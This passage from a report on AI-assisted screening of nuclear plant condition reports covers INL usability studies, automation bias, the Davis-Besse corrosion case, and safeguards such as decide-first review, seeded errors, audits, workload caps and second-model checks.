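The researchers note that the respondents probably did not include the maintenance analysts who would use the tool. Nobody had to find a mistake, so the survey shows that the explanations reassured respondents, which is useful only if the model is right. One respondent said they would dig into the data the first time the model's answer conflicted with theirs, and would be more willing to accept its answers in future if it proved correct, which shows how reliance might grow.

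In 2024, INL showed the tool to plant staff at a utility's innovation fair. After a demonstration lasting two to five minutes, between 14 and 24 employees answered each of four questions. Most saw nothing unnecessary on the screen, and several wanted more. Three comments mentioned a fear that AI would replace them. Seven people with maintenance experience then took part in longer usability sessions. Six of them correctly stated the model's current diagnosis when asked. The seventh got it wrong, and so could hardly have judged whether the diagnosis was correct.

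Most of the seven said they used the chart of influences to verify the diagnosis. This is weak verification because the chart comes from the same model and data as the diagnosis. If a sensor reads too high, the chart will show that the high reading led to the diagnosis, so the diagnosis will look well supported. A maintenance analyst could do better by comparing the reading with a second sensor.

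INL's work on information automation, which means collecting and delivering the information staff need for a job, consists of methods for analysing hazards and events. In *Optimizing Information Automation Using a New Method Based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Joe, Hettinger and colleagues (2023) examined a case where someone at a plant unintentionally started an emergency diesel generator. They found that staff had felt pressed for time, which exposed poor coordination within and between departments. They separately analysed a typical preventive maintenance program, identified 27 design requirements, and found that some parts of the organisation that should exchange information had no link between them.

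Neither analysis tested whether people catch software errors, but the event is still relevant because specialists who screen reports before a meeting are under the same pressure. *Mapping Data to Support Optimum Work Automation* (2024) also examines a significant event at a commercial plant. Idaho National Laboratory says the team analysed the event in detail and plotted the analysis on a model of the organisation to highlight weak areas, so this too is a study of how an event developed.

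An earlier INL analysis, *Using Information Automation and Human Technology Integration to Implement Integrated Operations* (Dainoff, Hettinger and Joe, 2022), considers how the NRC checks that a plant identifies its problems, and treats missing condition reports as a separate hazard. A specialist who reviews labels can correct a wrong one on a report about a leak, but this review cannot reveal a leak that nobody reported.

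### How consistent people are without software

A fair comparison has to include the mistakes people make without software. EPRI's estimate of a 1 to 2 per cent error rate for the most important screening fields is anecdotal, and there are few published figures on how often two screening teams agree. A plant could measure this itself by having two teams screen the same 200 old reports with the labels removed.

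The percentage of matching labels would be misleading by itself. If each team labelled 18 per cent of reports as CAQs purely at random, the teams would still agree on about 70 per cent. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two teams that agreed on 90 per cent of reports would have a kappa of about 0.66. The 93.4 per cent match between software and utilities in the INL test gives a kappa of about 0.78.

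If a plant's teams scored below 0.78 against each other, the software would match the staff's labels at least as well as one team matches another. The plant would then have a good argument for automating routine labels, but not for automating labels on the most serious reports, which are too rare to affect the score.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the boric acid in it had corroded through more than six inches of steel. Only the stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, still held back the high-pressure water.

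The leak had left plenty of evidence. Staff had seen boric acid on the lid during earlier outages and had written condition reports about it. In 2000 the deposits were rust-coloured and so hard that workers could not remove them all, and the plant restarted with some still in place. Inside the containment building, boric acid and rust clogged the radiation monitors' filters, which staff had to keep replacing. They also had to clean the coolers repeatedly. Leakage from unidentified sources had risen but remained below the limit in the plant's licence.

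Staff attributed the deposits to flanges above the lid, which had leaked before and could drip boric acid onto the lid without doing much damage. Each sign also had its own routine fix, such as replacing a filter or cleaning a cooler. The NRC's lessons-learned task force concluded in 2002 that the plant had given safety issues too little attention, and that the NRC had failed to put together the information it had. The reactor stayed shut for two years, and in 2005 the NRC fined the owner $5.45 million.

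Many qualified people can therefore see the evidence over several years and still miss a problem. Software that compared records might have connected the rusty filters with the deposits on the lid, which is harder for people who each handle one report. But a classifier trained on the plant's own records could have learned the staff's explanation along with their labels. Managers had also put too much weight on keeping the plant running, so even after a correct warning from software, someone would still have had to be willing to stop the reactor and look.

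### Getting reviewers to decide first

One remedy for automation bias is to have specialists enter their own label before they see the software's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people who chose lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask to see it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than those who immediately saw a suggestion with an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

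Some utility staff at the innovation fair also suggested that users reach their own conclusion before the tool displays its diagnosis. Walker and colleagues had considered a similar experiment to study trust, in which each match between user and model would build trust. A plant could use the same screen to count errors, since someone should recheck every report on which the user and the tool disagree.

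Specialists take longer when they decide before seeing the software's answer, so this makes more sense for a sample of reports than for all of them. If they labelled a random tenth of 6,000 reports this way, at three minutes each, the work would take 30 hours a year and cost $6,000. The plant could count these reports towards its random audit, and the specialists would keep in practice.

### Seeded errors, audits and workload limits

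Airports already use seeded errors. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the security officer notices them. Some evidence suggests that this kind of practice helps. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback.

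If a plant seeded 50 wrong labels a year and a specialist caught 35, the specialist's true catch rate would probably be between about 56 and 81 per cent. This estimate is rough, but better than assuming the specialist catches every error. It may also be too high, because seeding makes errors more common and so easier to catch. The plant would have to tell staff that seeding takes place, and restore the correct labels before anyone relied on them.

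US rules for medical laboratories combine audits with workload limits. A technician who examines cervical smears may look at no more than 100 slides a day, and the laboratory must re-examine at least 10 per cent of the cases that each technician found normal, including some from high-risk patients. The work resembles reviewing dismissed condition reports, because nearly every case is normal and a miss can be serious. Regulators thought these rules necessary, but that doesn't prove that 100 slides or 10 per cent is the right number.

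A plant could similarly cap the number of labels a specialist confirms in one sitting and have a colleague re-examine some of the dismissed reports without seeing the first answer. The cap would have to apply during outages too. Reports over the cap should wait or go to another qualified person, not to the software.

### Explanations and second models

The evidence that explaining a machine's advice helps people catch its errors is weak. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on tasks that included judging whether a review was positive. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. In INL's two-person trial, by contrast, the list of influential temperatures made the participants more sceptical, because they knew the equipment well enough to find the list odd. An explanation probably helps most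 when the reviewer could have made the decision alone, which is another reason to keep staff in practice.

A confidence figure can mislead a reviewer too. In a 2023 report, Walker and colleagues tested several models on plant data unlike the data they had learned from. Each model gave a range that should have contained the true value 95 per cent of the time. For one common type, a random forest, the range contained the true value 43 per cent of the time for the mildest outliers and 4 per cent for the most extreme. The researchers recommend also showing how unfamiliar the data are, which would fit EPRI's suggestion of sending unfamiliar reports to people.

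The remaining remedy is to have a second model check the first, and to send a report to a specialist whenever either model labels it a CAQ. The software in the INL test missed about 191 of a unit's 1,104 CAQs a year. If a second model independently missed the same share, the two together would miss only about 33, but they would raise roughly twice as many false alarms.

Models are rarely that independent. If the second model repeated half of the first model's misses, both would miss about 96 CAQs. Two classifiers trained on the same utility's labels would share any consistent mistake in those labels. With language models, buying from different vendors may not help much. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent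 of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

Automatic checks of drafted text are also imperfect. In INL's maintenance tool, a language model answers questions, and a second program splits each answer into separate facts and compares them with source documents. The best version of this program agreed with human evaluators about 70 per cent of the time. It could direct a planner to doubtful sentences in a draft, but the planner would still need to read the others.

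The tool can also combine the diagnoses of several models by voting, but a vote can hide a disagreement that a reviewer should know about. If two models classify a pump as healthy and a third detects a fault, the screen should show the disagreement, because that pump deserves a closer look than one on which all three agree.
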